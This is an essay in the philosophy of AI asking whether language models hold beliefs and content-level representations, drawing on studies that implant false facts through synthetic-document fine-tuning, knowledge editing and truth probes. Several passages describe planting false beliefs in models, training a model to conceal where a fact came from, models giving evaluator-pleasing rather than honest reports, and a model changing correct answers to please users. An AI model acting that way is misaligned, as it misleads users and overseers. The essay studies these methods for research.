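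These errors complicate a test of content sensitivity. Validity depends only on an argument's form, so people who reject the argument about cats but accept the one about roses are responding too much to content. Their beliefs about flowers influence their judgement in a way that makes sense, since a false conclusion is a good reason to suspect an argument. By Pylyshyn's criterion this is a cognitive effect, even though it leads them to misjudge validity.

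In a language model, the same errors could have a different cause. "Roses are flowers" is both true and probable text, and language models are known to favour probable outputs even where probability should not matter. An experimenter could separate truth from probability by telling the model a story in which roses are a kind of insect. The story makes the conclusion false without changing how often the words occurred together in training. If the model then rejected the argument more often, its errors would depend on what it took to be true. If it made the same errors, text statistics would be the more likely cause, provided it had understood the story.

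Millière describes a common defence of neural networks, that no one should hold them to a higher standard than people. This is fair, but only up to a point. Most adults would be slow at adding 46 and 37 in base nine, and some would write 83 out of habit. We would not conclude that they had no grasp of number. But we have other evidence about them, since they can usually state the rule, see the mistake when someone points it out, and do better with more time and a sheet of paper.

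Researchers can look for the same evidence in a model. If its wrong answers in base nine are mostly the correct answers in base ten, a habit is overriding the stated rule. If they are mostly slips in carrying, the model is following the rule, but a processing limit keeps it from doing so reliably. Writing out each step should help in the second case, and may help in the first if it reminds the model of the rule. A model that passed the comprehension check but always answered as if in base ten would be stranger than either, because it could use the rule's content to describe the rule but not to apply it.

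People and models also differ in how they receive the new rule. A person who spent a year using base nine would eventually stop writing 83. A model in these experiments reads the rule once, in its context, while its weights still reflect training on an enormous number of ordinary sums. Training the model on the new rule would remove that disadvantage, but the model might learn only the particular answers it was trained on.

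## When a network is taught something false, do the consequences follow?

A belief has wider effects than a set of memorised answers. A cook who comes to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F will set the oven higher, and will also expect a bakery to spend more on fuel and replace its ovens sooner, even if nobody has mentioned these effects. So if researchers teach a network a false claim, and its answers to other questions change as the claim would lead us to expect, that is evidence for a cognitive explanation. A true claim would make a poor test, because the network may already have learned its consequences.

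### Ripple effects

The first experiments of this kind used knowledge editing, which changes a few weights directly. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues identified the layers of a language model that contributed most to retrieving a fact, then changed weights there so that the model generated text locating the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Researchers judged such edits mainly by whether the model output the new claim.

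In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues tested edited models for what they called ripple effects, the changes to related facts that should follow from changing one fact. If a model is edited to identify Jack Depp as Johnny Depp's son, it should also identify Lily-Rose Depp as Jack's sister. The editing methods they tested often changed the first answer without changing the second, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. In 2024 Derek Powell and colleagues found a similar gap when they edited models to put things in new categories. A model edited to classify a breed of dog as a cat, for example, should also change its answers about the breed's other properties. The edited models did this more often than chance, but much less consistently than people.

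Each of these edits introduced one association without stating its consequences, so a model that got a consequence right had probably inferred it. Models mostly failed to do this, which shows that a model can repeat a claim without using it. However, the failures may reflect the editing methods more than the networks, since an edit can redirect one route to a fact and leave other routes unchanged.

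### An oven at 450°F

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted whole stories instead of single associations. They chose 24 false claims of varying plausibility. Nine were egregious, such as that gravity follows an inverse-cube law or that angry honeybees can break the sound barrier. Five were subtle, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. Five concerned events from before the model's training data ended, such as that Kansas voters approved an abortion amendment they in fact rejected, and five concerned later events. They counted the cake claim as egregious, though it is much less absurd than another claim in that group, that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places.

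For each claim, the researchers had a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. They then implanted the claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by three methods. The first was prompting. Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions to place before the conversation, and the researchers kept the most effective. The second was direct editing. They split the description into single sentences and used AlphaEdit to change the model's weights so that, for example, it would complete "The optimal temperature for cake baking is" with 450°F. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model wrote 40,000 invented textbook passages, news articles and other documents that supported the claim, and the researchers trained Llama on these along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

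The researchers first tested whether the model used the claim when a question didn't mention it. In the cake case, they asked for the code for a smart oven, for advice about safety in a commercial bakery, and for an estimate of what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. That spending depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out answers that didn't clearly fit either.

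The prompted and fine-tuned models usually answered in line with the false claims, but the edited models mostly did not. The prompted and fine-tuned models were less reliable in practical tasks when the claim was egregious. One of the subtle claims was that traders unconsciously favour prices at certain ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When the researchers asked for help with a trading program, the prompted and fine-tuned models built this claim into it. The edited model listed Fibonacci levels among other standard indicators, as an ordinary trading manual might. Direct editing did badly even though the researchers had edited in every sentence of the story.

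Fine-tuned models held to the false claims more firmly than prompted models when challenged. The researchers told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. The prompted model then correctly said that the Kansas amendment had failed, while the fine-tuned model repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%. In four-turn debates against another model, fine-tuned models mostly kept to their claims and defended them with details from the story, whereas prompted models often gave theirs up.

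Longer reasoning made little difference to the fine-tuned models. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, which is trained to reason before it answers, and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. It switched between the implanted claim and the true one partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. In one answer about cakes, it noted that 350°F was the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

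Fine-tuning on the egregious claims was less successful. The model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as the error. When models saw the true and false stories side by side and had to choose the more likely one, they rarely chose an egregious falsehood. A student might similarly use a formula from an exam sheet in every calculation while knowing that it is misprinted.

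Fine-tuning generally worked better for more plausible false answers. On most measures, the probability that the original model gave to a false answer accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in how well fine-tuning worked. We would expect something similar of a rational person, who needs more evidence for an unlikely claim than for a likely one.

But the models were much less rational about where the evidence came from. Every training document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. Except for egregious claims, the notice had little or no effect on whether the models took up the claim. It also made no difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. When asked directly, the models could recognise from the notice that the documents were untrustworthy, yet the claims still guided their later answers.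 This fits the comparison of training with a drug better than the comparison with reading.

Evidence in the context had a much stronger effect. When a simulated web search returned the true story, the fine-tuned models often abandoned the false one. A search that returned the false story swayed the original model about as much, although it had learned the truth in training. These models seem to defer to any page that looks authoritative, so abandoning a claim after a search is weak evidence that a model never held it.

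Training could also make a model bring up a claim where it was irrelevant. One model learned that a drug for the disease ALS had excelled in trials, and then mentioned the drug when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. Mixing web pages into the training data and marking the synthetic documents with a special tag made this rarer. A claim can therefore turn up in a new setting because training made it prominent rather than because it is relevant there.

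### Truth probes

A model might repeat a claim and still represent it internally as false. Researchers check for this with truth probes, which look for a pattern in the model's activations that separates true statements from false ones.

Early truth probes failed on negated sentences. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but none of their sentences contained the word "not". When Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. Training the probes on some negated sentences didn't solve the problem.

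The probes had presumably found some property that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not in negated ones. Many properties could fit, because researchers can train a probe only on statements whose truth is settled, and most of those are also widely believed and easy to look up. Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid using known answers by searching for a pattern that classified a sentence and its negation oppositely. But common beliefs are also fairly consistent, so the search could find a pattern that tracks them instead of truth, and this method turned out to be fragile too.

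Slocum and colleagues trained their own truth probes on 200 statements about categories, such as whether a name belongs to a company or a plant, and tested them on other simple statements. They then applied the probes to the true and false answers to questions about each implanted claim. For the cake claim, a probe should classify 350°F as true and 450°F as false in the original model, and the reverse in a model that has adopted the claim. Both prompting and fine-tuning mostly reversed the probes' classifications, except for the most egregious claims.

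The reversal after prompting is a problem for using these probes to measure belief. Prompted models gave up their claims under mild pressure, so what the probes detect can change when a model is only following its instructions temporarily. The probes also transferred poorly to statements formatted as conversations, marking many false claims as true even in the original model.

The researchers also ran a stricter test of whether any probe could tell the implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model and added 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. The probe detected most of the false claims implanted by fine-tuning, but it missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended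 and three of the five about events shortly before.

A probe that catches a false claim may be detecting the model's disbelief or how the model learned the claim. The researchers broke down the pattern that one such probe had found and saw that it depended partly on features for hypothetical situations and partly on features for how normal something was. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, which may explain the normality features. A model could retain this sign of where it learned a claim without disbelieving it, just as people can often remember that a fact came from a particular magazine without doubting it. The features for hypothetical situations are more suggestive of disbelief, since the model may have stored some of the claims rather like suppositions.

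### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state is more like a belief the better it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They introduced these standards for the beliefs a model would form in ordinary training, so applying them to implanted claims takes some adjustment.

By accuracy, Herrmann and Levinstein mean that the state is mostly right where the model ought to know the answer. They argue that beliefs should help explain a model's success, and true beliefs do so better than false ones. A deliberately false claim can't meet this condition, but we can require a probe to be right about ordinary facts before we trust its results on cakes. Slocum's standard probes were right about such facts, at least for short statements. Herrmann and Levinstein also consider requiring beliefs to be reasonable given the evidence, but reject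 this for most models because it is hard to test. They allow that it may suit models trained on specially prepared text, as these models were. By that standard, taking up a claim from documents explicitly marked as false counts against belief.

The standard of coherence covers both logic and wording. If a model has confidence *p* that cakes bake at 450°F, its confidence that they do not should be 1 − *p*, and its confidence that they bake at 450°F *and* contain butter should be no higher than *p*. Rewording the claim shouldn't change *p*. The models did well on wording. They were fine-tuned only on English documents, but their answers agreed with the false claims as much in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English. The main probe test only compared two rival answers, so it did not test negations, on which earlier probes had failed. The model's treatment of the inverse-cube law was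 incoherent, because it used the law in calculations but rejected it in a text.

Uniformity requires that one way of reading the state work for every subject. If the network represented truth in one direction for numbers and in the opposite direction for cities, a probe trained on numbers would be useless for cities. Encouragingly, probes trained on categories of companies, artists and plants gave sensible results on baking and elections.

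The remaining standard, use, requires that the state guide what the model does. A state that marked a sentence as true but had no effect on the model's behaviour would be a strange thing to call a belief. Slocum and colleagues measured behaviour and probe verdicts separately, and the prompted models show that the two can disagree. A direct test would shift the fine-tuned model's activations until the probe again classified 350°F as true, then check whether the recipe, the oven code and the maintenance estimate all changed back. If only the recipe changed back, the probe would have found something narrower than a belief about baking.

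On these standards, the plausible claims come fairly close to beliefs and the wildest ones don't.

### Answers in the training text

The evidence that consequences follow is weaker than it looks, because the training text stated many of them. The story about Fibonacci ratios included trading firms that had built the effect into their algorithms, and a hedge fund that had improved its predictions by 23% as a result. When the fine-tuned model recommended building the effect into a trading program, it had to infer very little. The same story described brain scans of traders looking at price charts. When asked whether finance students should take neuroscience courses, the model said yes and cited the scans.

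The researchers had a good reason to include consequences, since a claim alone often doesn't determine them. If gravity follows an inverse-cube law, the Earth's year may have a different length, or something else may keep it the same. Researchers who want to implant a convincing belief should say which, but they should leave the consequences out if they want to know whether a model can draw conclusions from the belief.

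An experiment by Slocum and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate the two possibilities. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of different instructions used to produce them. More variety made little difference to performance on direct questions about the claim but greatly improved it on questions about related matters. They conclude that varied documents force a model to fit the claim into the rest of its knowledge. But varied documents probably also mention more of the claim's consequences, which would give the model more ready-made answers.

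The grading is another reason for doubt. For numerical estimates, the judge's instructions counted an answer as showing the false belief only if it contained specific details of the false story, such as a temperature of 450°F. They classed an answer that discussed the energy use of ovens without giving a temperature as ambiguous. So a model that reasoned from the false story to a larger maintenance budget without stating such details could get no credit, while one that mentioned 450°F and then got the calculation wrong could pass. The test shows that a claim turns up in relevant places, but not that the model draws the conclusions the claim implies.

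### Leaving the consequences out

A better experiment would withhold some consequences from the training text. Before producing any documents, researchers would list what follows from the claim and divide the list in two. They would then remove from the documents every sentence that stated or hinted at a consequence in one half. After training, they would compare the model's answers on the two halves. A second model, trained with the halves exchanged, would show whether one half was easier. A model that had only learned answers given in the training text should do well on the consequences it had read and badly on the others.

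Even then, a withheld answer might come from loose association, as with the drug in the career advice. Claims with numbers in them allow a sharper test. Suppose that gravity weakens with the *n*th power of distance:

F = G m₁m₂ / rⁿ

For planets on circular orbits around the same star, the length of the year *T* then depends on distance as

T ∝ r^((n+1)/2)

The real law of gravity has *n* = 2, so a planet four times as far from the sun as the Earth takes 4^1.5 = 8 years to complete an orbit. With *n* = 3 it would take 16 years and with *n* = 4 it would take 32, assuming that the Earth's year stays the same. Researchers could train three models on documents that were identical except for the exponent and never mentioned the length of a year. If the models answered 8, 16 and 32, their answers would depend on what each had learned about gravity, since their training differed in no other way.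 Merely learning to bring up an inverse-cube law in physics questions would not explain an answer of 16.

Failure would be harder to interpret. The models would need the chance to write out their reasoning, which helped earlier models use facts from their weights. Even then, a model may not apply the inverse-cube law simply because the law is so implausible. A claim about an invented star system would avoid this problem.

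Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, ran something close to the experiment with withheld consequences, but for a different purpose. They wanted one model that would take up any fact a researcher chose, without new training each time. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand facts, most of them false, and put the relevant fact inside a special tag before each document. They then put new false facts in the tag that the model had seen no documents about.

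One such fact was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The questions asked for the elevation of North America's highest national capital, or for an itinerary suited to the climate and altitude of Canada's capital. No training document could have supplied the answers. On questions about causes and on numerical estimates, the model acted on these new facts nearly as often as models fine-tuned on each fact separately, except for facts about events after its original training data. It did worse than those models on practical tasks, where it more often named the prompt as its source, and it abandoned the facts more easily when contradicted.

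In a separate series of runs with simple questions, the original model acted on a new fact without citing the prompt in 9% of its answers. That share rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rates were lower for false facts from two public collections.

These results show that a network can work out consequences that its training text never stated. However, the fact was in the context, and earlier experiments had already found that networks reason much better from their context than from facts in their weights. Training mainly changed how the model treated the fact. The original model often accepted it too, but nearly always mentioned its source. The harder case, in which a false fact is stored in the weights and its consequences are withheld, still needs to be tested separately.

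### Believing and pretending

Drawing the right conclusions from a false claim would not be enough to show that a model believes it. In Chalmers's terms, the model might only suppose that New York is in the Himalayas, and it would still infer that the city has thin air and steep streets. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a related objection to synthetic documents: there is as much reason to suspect role-play in the beliefs they implant as in any others a model seems to have.

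Slocum and colleagues have some evidence that the fine-tuned models are not just pretending. They instructed an ordinary model to pretend that each false claim was true. It did well on simple questions but dropped the claims when asked to examine its own reasoning. When a wrong answer would cause real harm, it also abandoned the subtle claims and those about earlier events much more readily than the fine-tuned models did. And when they trained a model on conversations that instructed it to pretend, the model dropped the claim once they removed the instruction. Fine-tuning on documents therefore has an effect that an instruction to pretend does not, but it may still produce a more persistent kind of pretence that needs no instruction.

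Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of pretence inside the model. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle layers into words that the model is inclined to produce. With it they measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared as the model answered. In the original model these words were prominent when the prompt contained a false fact, but in the trained model they appeared no more strongly when the fact in the tag was false than when it was true.

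They are more cautious about a second stage of training, in which they rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. This could teach a model to hide the source of the fact without changing what it takes to be true. In a related result, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce a system that reports its beliefs honestly, even if the feedback is always correct. A model could instead learn to give the answers its evaluators would accept, which during training would be the same as the honest ones.

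The best reason to doubt that the trained model believed what it was told is probably that words for falsity became more prominent again when the same false statements appeared in the prompt without the tag. The tag has no bearing on where New York is, so a belief about the city wouldn't explain the change. The change could come from a belief about the tag, such as that its contents are reliable. Researchers could test this by telling the model that someone had filled the tag with errors.

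## What does explanation by content add?

When a model says that New York City has thin air, someone with enough time could have predicted that answer without knowing what New York is. They would need only the model's weights, the numbers that stand for the prompt's tokens, and instructions for multiplying and adding them, because every step from the prompt to the probabilities of the next token is arithmetic. What more do we learn from the claim that the model represents New York as a city in the Himalayas?

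The code box raises the same question. The currents in its circuits determine every spike, so English spelling is not an additional cause. An engineer who traced the currents could predict the spikes for any word in any language, but would not learn from this why the pattern holds for English words and disappears for German ones. If content adds anything to the explanation, it adds generalisations that connect the spikes to English spelling.

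### Generalisations over meaning

Pylyshyn argues that some regularities hold only in terms of how a system represents its inputs. One example is the recruiting poster, which works in any wording with the right meaning. Another is that mixing a light that looks yellow with one that looks red gives a light that looks orange, whatever their wavelengths. The yellow light may have a single wavelength of 580 nanometres or combine wavelengths of 530 and 650, and the red can be produced in endless ways.

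A sceptic could restate this law without referring to content. Lights that look the same have the same effect on each of the three kinds of colour-sensitive cell in the eye, so a biologist could group them by that effect. Similarly, researchers could number Claude 3.5 Haiku's multilingual features for smallness instead of naming them, and still say which later features they activate.

Researchers who know that a feature represents smallness can predict that it will respond to "diminutive", or to a word for "small" in a language they have never tested. Without that knowledge, researchers who have only a number and a list of past inputs must run the network to find out. They also can't explain why "large" is the right answer, rather than just the network's output, when someone asks for the opposite of "small".

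Shea and Yetman make a related argument from the robustness of behaviour. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Haiku's features for Texas with features for California, the model named Sacramento instead of Austin. An explanation in terms of weights would need a separate long calculation for each state. The explanation that the model names the capital of whichever state it represents covers all of them, including states that nobody has tried. Yetman requires an explanation to be informative as well as general, because a statement like "what happens, happens" applies to every case without explaining any of them.

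An explanation by content must name the right content. The language model BERT learned to predict whether one sentence follows from another partly by checking whether the second used only words from the first. This shortcut works for many ordinary pairs, but it would also count "The doctor paid the actor" as following from "The actor paid the doctor". BERT succeeds reliably on ordinary test sentences but not on sentences chosen to expose the shortcut. We can explain both results by saying that BERT tracked shared words, but not by saying that it tracked whether one sentence follows from another.

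### Could a network just look up its answers?

A network that had stored its answers would not need representations to produce them. A look-up table lists an output for each input, and a big enough table can perform any finite task. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" sequences from its training data. Yetman points out that this could describe only the task, since every language model combines tokens according to how they occur in text. It could also be a claim about method, namely that the model retrieves stored sequences.

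A complete table would be too large to build, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of twenty tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A smaller table contains only what someone put into it, so a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. Yetman therefore looks at how models handle inputs that can't have been in their training data. For example, the Othello network predicted legal moves in games with an opening that was excluded from its training data.

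In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 sixty examples that paired the names of colours with their RGB codes, which are three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. They then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum, given their codes. The right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the examples paired codes and names at random. Since GPT-3 might have memorised the real codes, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole set, which gave each colour the wrong code but kept neighbouring colours close together. The model scored 36% on this version.

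Memorised codes would not have helped after the rotation, so the model must have used some knowledge of how the colours relate to one another. Its scores were low, partly because the marking was strict. An answer of "wine" counted as wrong if the listed name was "dark red".

A more plausible look-up view replaces exact matches with approximate ones. Suppose a translation program has stored the French for "cat" and "kitten", and compares English words by their pairs of adjacent letters. It has never seen "kitty", but it correctly gives *chaton* because "kitty" shares the pairs *ki*, *it* and *tt* with "kitten". Yetman replies that this program has representations, because it compares its input with stored states that carry information about letters. The writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, and Yetman similarly replies that compressing text into something useful for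 prediction is one way to form representations.

This reply shows only that the program has very modest representations, which are about letters, not cats. "Mitten" shares four pairs with "kitten", one more than "kitty" does, so if the program had never seen "mitten" either, it would translate that as *chaton* too. The important question is which inputs a network treats as similar. If it groups words by spelling, it should make mistakes like this one. If it groups "small" with "petit", it is using something much closer to meaning, and approximate look-up is then one account of how it uses content.

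Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add numbers as on a clock, where nine plus five is two, and found that it learned to calculate the answers. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the network first memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on all others. Much later in training, it became accurate on sums it had never seen. It had learned to place the numbers around a circle and add them there, and it then lost the parts that held the memorised answers. A defender of look-up therefore can't explain this network as going from each group of inputs to an answer in a single step.

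So training can replace a look-up table with a procedure even when the table already gives the right answer to every training example. The network was small and had a single task, and large models do memorise a great deal. Yetman claims only that look-up can't explain everything they do.

Success at a new task doesn't prove that a system has the relevant representation, either. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never taken. She may get there by using a map, but also by trying every road or taking every right turn. She may also have a good map and fail to arrive because of roadworks. To tell whether she used a map, we have to look at how she chose her route.

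The Othello network uses its representation of the board to compute moves. But when Nanda and colleagues examined its activations, they found that late in a game it often computes its next move before it has computed the board. Almost every empty square is a legal move by then, so finding one takes little information about the board. An explanation by content can therefore be right about a network's early moves and wrong about its later ones.

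### Psychology without content

Stephen Stich accepts that minds have structured inner states but denies that psychology needs to say what they represent. *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (Stich, 2011) returns to an argument he first published in 1978, based on a thought experiment in which he has an exact duplicate on a distant planet. When Stich says "Eisenhower played golf", he expresses a belief about an American president, while his duplicate uses the same words to express a belief about some other statesman. The beliefs are about different people and could differ in truth, so by ordinary standards they have different contents. But the two men are identical inside, and Stich holds that a psychological explanation may use only what such duplicates share. He concludes that it should classify their states by form rather than content.

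For Stich, a state's form depends on how it interacts with other states, not on a shape visible in the brain. For example, a state has the form "P or Q" partly because it combines with "not Q" to produce "P". As Wallis notes, most of Stich's arguments are about belief and desire, but this one applies to explanation by content in general. It would therefore count against explaining networks by content even if networks have no beliefs.

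Networks are also easy to duplicate, since anyone can copy a file of weights. Two copies of a model on different planets would write the same sentences about "Australia", even if the planets' Australias differed. The weights are enough to explain why both copies write "Canberra", but to explain why one is right and the other wrong, we have to mention the two countries. For this reason, some of Stich's critics reject the premise that psychology may use only what duplicates share.

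Fodor instead proposed a "narrow" kind of content that duplicates do share. Stich replies that psychologists who classified states by narrow content could not state many of their generalisations. Egan (1989) argues that Stich's own theory captures no generalisations that content-based theories miss, and that it seems unable to explain a large class of behaviour that those theories explain easily.

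This complaint is especially serious for networks. Because form depends on a state's interactions, two networks that start from different random weights will seldom have states of exactly the same form, even if both have learned that Paris is the capital of France. A psychology of forms might need a new theory for each network. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) treated the lack of a shared feature in units and weights as a reason to doubt that separate beliefs exist. One could also conclude that the networks share content rather than form. Stich himself says that his syntactic account does not fit comfortably with connectionism.

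### Mathematics with a gloss

Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, gives content a more modest role than her reply to Stich might suggest. She discusses a theory of how people reach for things. In this theory, the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. If a cup is at (30, 40) and the hand is at (10, 15), the hand has to move by

(30, 40) − (10, 15) = (20, 25)

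A mariner who knows where the ship and a buried treasure lie relative to the home port can set a course by the same subtraction. Egan argues that the mathematical function explains how the mechanism works, and that the function would be the same in a brain or on a ship. When theorists add that the numbers represent a hand and a cup, they connect the mathematics with the ability they set out to explain. Egan calls this addition an intentional gloss.

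The choice of gloss depends partly on its audience. Egan imagines a visual mechanism with states that, on Earth, track the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an identical mechanism tracks shadows and helps its owner see just as well. A textbook for both planets could say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. In Egan's story, the book sells badly because readers want to know how creatures see the things around them, and the book leaves that to an appendix.

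Describing a response as a mistake is also part of the gloss. In poor light, the mechanism on Earth may respond to a shadow as it would to an edge. It still computes the same function, so its response is a mistake only relative to the task of seeing what is where. Similarly, an edge detector in an image classifier would do the same arithmetic on a picture of sound frequencies, where there are no edges of objects to detect.

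Egan still thinks the gloss has a purpose, whereas Noam Chomsky would leave claims about what inner states represent out of the science. Egan answers that scientists set out to explain how organisms see, grasp and understand, and that without the gloss they could not show that the mathematics had explained any of this.

Realists about content think it has a larger role in explanation. They point out that perceptual psychologists identify the states they study by what those states represent, such as shapes and colours, and that their explanations succeed (*The Computational Theory of Mind*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Egan answers that the mathematical description identifies the mechanism, and that psychologists are describing that mechanism informally when they refer to edges and surfaces.

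The two sides are closer than this suggests. Egan includes some facts about the environment in the theory itself, for example that sharp changes of brightness at several scales usually mark physical boundaries. The theory then describes a state that tracks boundaries, a process that uses the state, and why using it leads to success. On Shea's account, those three things are much of what it takes for the state to represent boundaries. The two sides still disagree about whether the state has one correct content. Egan thinks it is more or less futile to try to decide whether a frog's visual state represents flies or small dark moving things.

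Egan's view also works best when people already understand the relevant mathematical function, as they do for reaching and clock addition. For most of what a language model does, researchers have no such function, only billions of weights. "The model represents Dallas as being in Texas" is then more informative than any mathematics they could offer instead. Egan could accept this and treat the content as a placeholder until someone finds the mathematics, but for now the content provides much of the explanation.

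### Four answers compared

One answer is that Pylyshyn's distinction carries over to networks intact, as Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed for the networks of the 1980s. Defenders of this answer can say that the distinction sorts regularities rather than parts of a system. Pylyshyn notes that an observer can trace the code box's spelling pattern to what it represents without knowing how the box was built. Similarly, a language model's spelling depends on the language it is writing in, but its maximum context length doesn't, even though the same weights store its knowledge and process its input.

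This answer works least well for facts that a network learns in training. A model that reads "A is B" in its context can usually infer "B is A", but a model fine-tuned on "A is B" often can't. If both are cases of learning what is true, the difference needs an explanation, and that explanation seems to involve how the weights store the fact. The cognitive and functional parts of the explanation are then hard to separate.

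The distinction might instead carry over by degrees. Millière makes a similar point about learned routines, which can be more or less specific to particular contents. The evidence fits this view well. A network's procedure for retrieving capitals worked with one unfamiliar wording and mostly failed with another, and false claims that researchers implanted in a model guided its answers more reliably when they were plausible. But how widely a routine applies is different from how widely a single belief affects behaviour. A network could score high on one scale and low on the other, so anyone who calls an explanation "mostly cognitive" has to say which scale they mean.

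A more radical answer is that the distinction fails, because a trained network has no architecture apart from its knowledge. Its design does almost nothing until training sets the weights, and learning one new fact can change any of them. Classical computers separate the processor from a memory that it can read and write, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neural networks don't depend on a clean separation. Randy Gallistel and Adam King think that minds need this separation. They cite western scrub jays, which remember what food they hid, where and when, and can combine these records in ways that nothing could have prepared in advance, for instance to work out whether the food has spoiled. Critics reply that networks without a separate read-write memory can do at least some of what the birds do.

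Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument against separate beliefs has a narrower conclusion than the radical answer. The radical answer is convincing as an objection to sorting individual weights into facts and operations. It is less convincing for a language model in use, whose weights stay fixed while its context changes. The model can also write an intermediate result into the context and use it later, which gives it something like a separate memory.

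Finally, Pylyshyn's distinction may be only a choice of description. Egan's view of content suggests this, although she does not apply it to the distinction. So does Daniel Dennett's view that we adopt an "intentional stance" when we explain a system by its beliefs and goals. According to the Encyclopedia, Dennett holds that if the behavioural evidence fits two conflicting interpretations of a thinker equally well, no further fact determines which is correct. This view is attractive where two contents lead to the same predictions, as they may when we ask whether a direction represents Paris or a pattern in what people write about Paris.

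But the choice is not always free. Someone who described the code box's spelling pattern as part of its architecture would wrongly expect the pattern to continue in German. Even if both descriptions are available, as a defender of free choice could reply, one is more useful because it correctly describes what the pattern depends on, which is a fact about the box.

### Does a cognitive level amount to a mind?

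Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a system has beliefs and desires only if it has both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They think language models clearly have the representations, but whether they have the dispositions is an open question. The best evidence they find comes from games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. After playing the responder, an early version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous proposals, as if it had learned something about the other player's position.

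The main difficulty is that a small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation may involve a different agent with its own goals, or that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may produce all the different behaviour. The second suggestion is hard to test because almost any answer might please somebody. To support it, researchers would have to use the goal to predict what a model will do, for example that it will change a correct answer when the user seems to want a different one.

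Even a system with beliefs and desires might not be conscious, because representation and reasoning do not require awareness. When people work out that "he" means John and not Fred, they draw on what they know about books and gifts, usually without noticing the inference. Pylyshyn considers it a major discovery of twentieth-century cognitive science that people cannot consciously inspect most of what goes on in intelligent behaviour. The states Yetman treats as typical representations, such as cognitive maps and feature detectors, also need not be conscious.

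In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) distinguish two senses of "conscious". A state is access-conscious if a system can use it widely in reasoning, report and action. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as with pain. Language models may already have some access consciousness, but that would not settle whether they feel anything.

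Theories of phenomenal consciousness differ on which level of description matters. Under some, the right computations are enough, while others require a particular physical causal structure or the organisation of a living body. To show how much depends on this, Chandaria and colleagues calculated, under different assumptions, the probability that current language models are conscious. The results ran from below 0.01 to about 0.8, though they warn that this is not an empirical estimate of the range. A cognitive explanation of a model's behaviour would help in judging whether the model is conscious under a computational theory, provided it described the kind of computation the theory requires, but it would help little under a theory that requires a living body.
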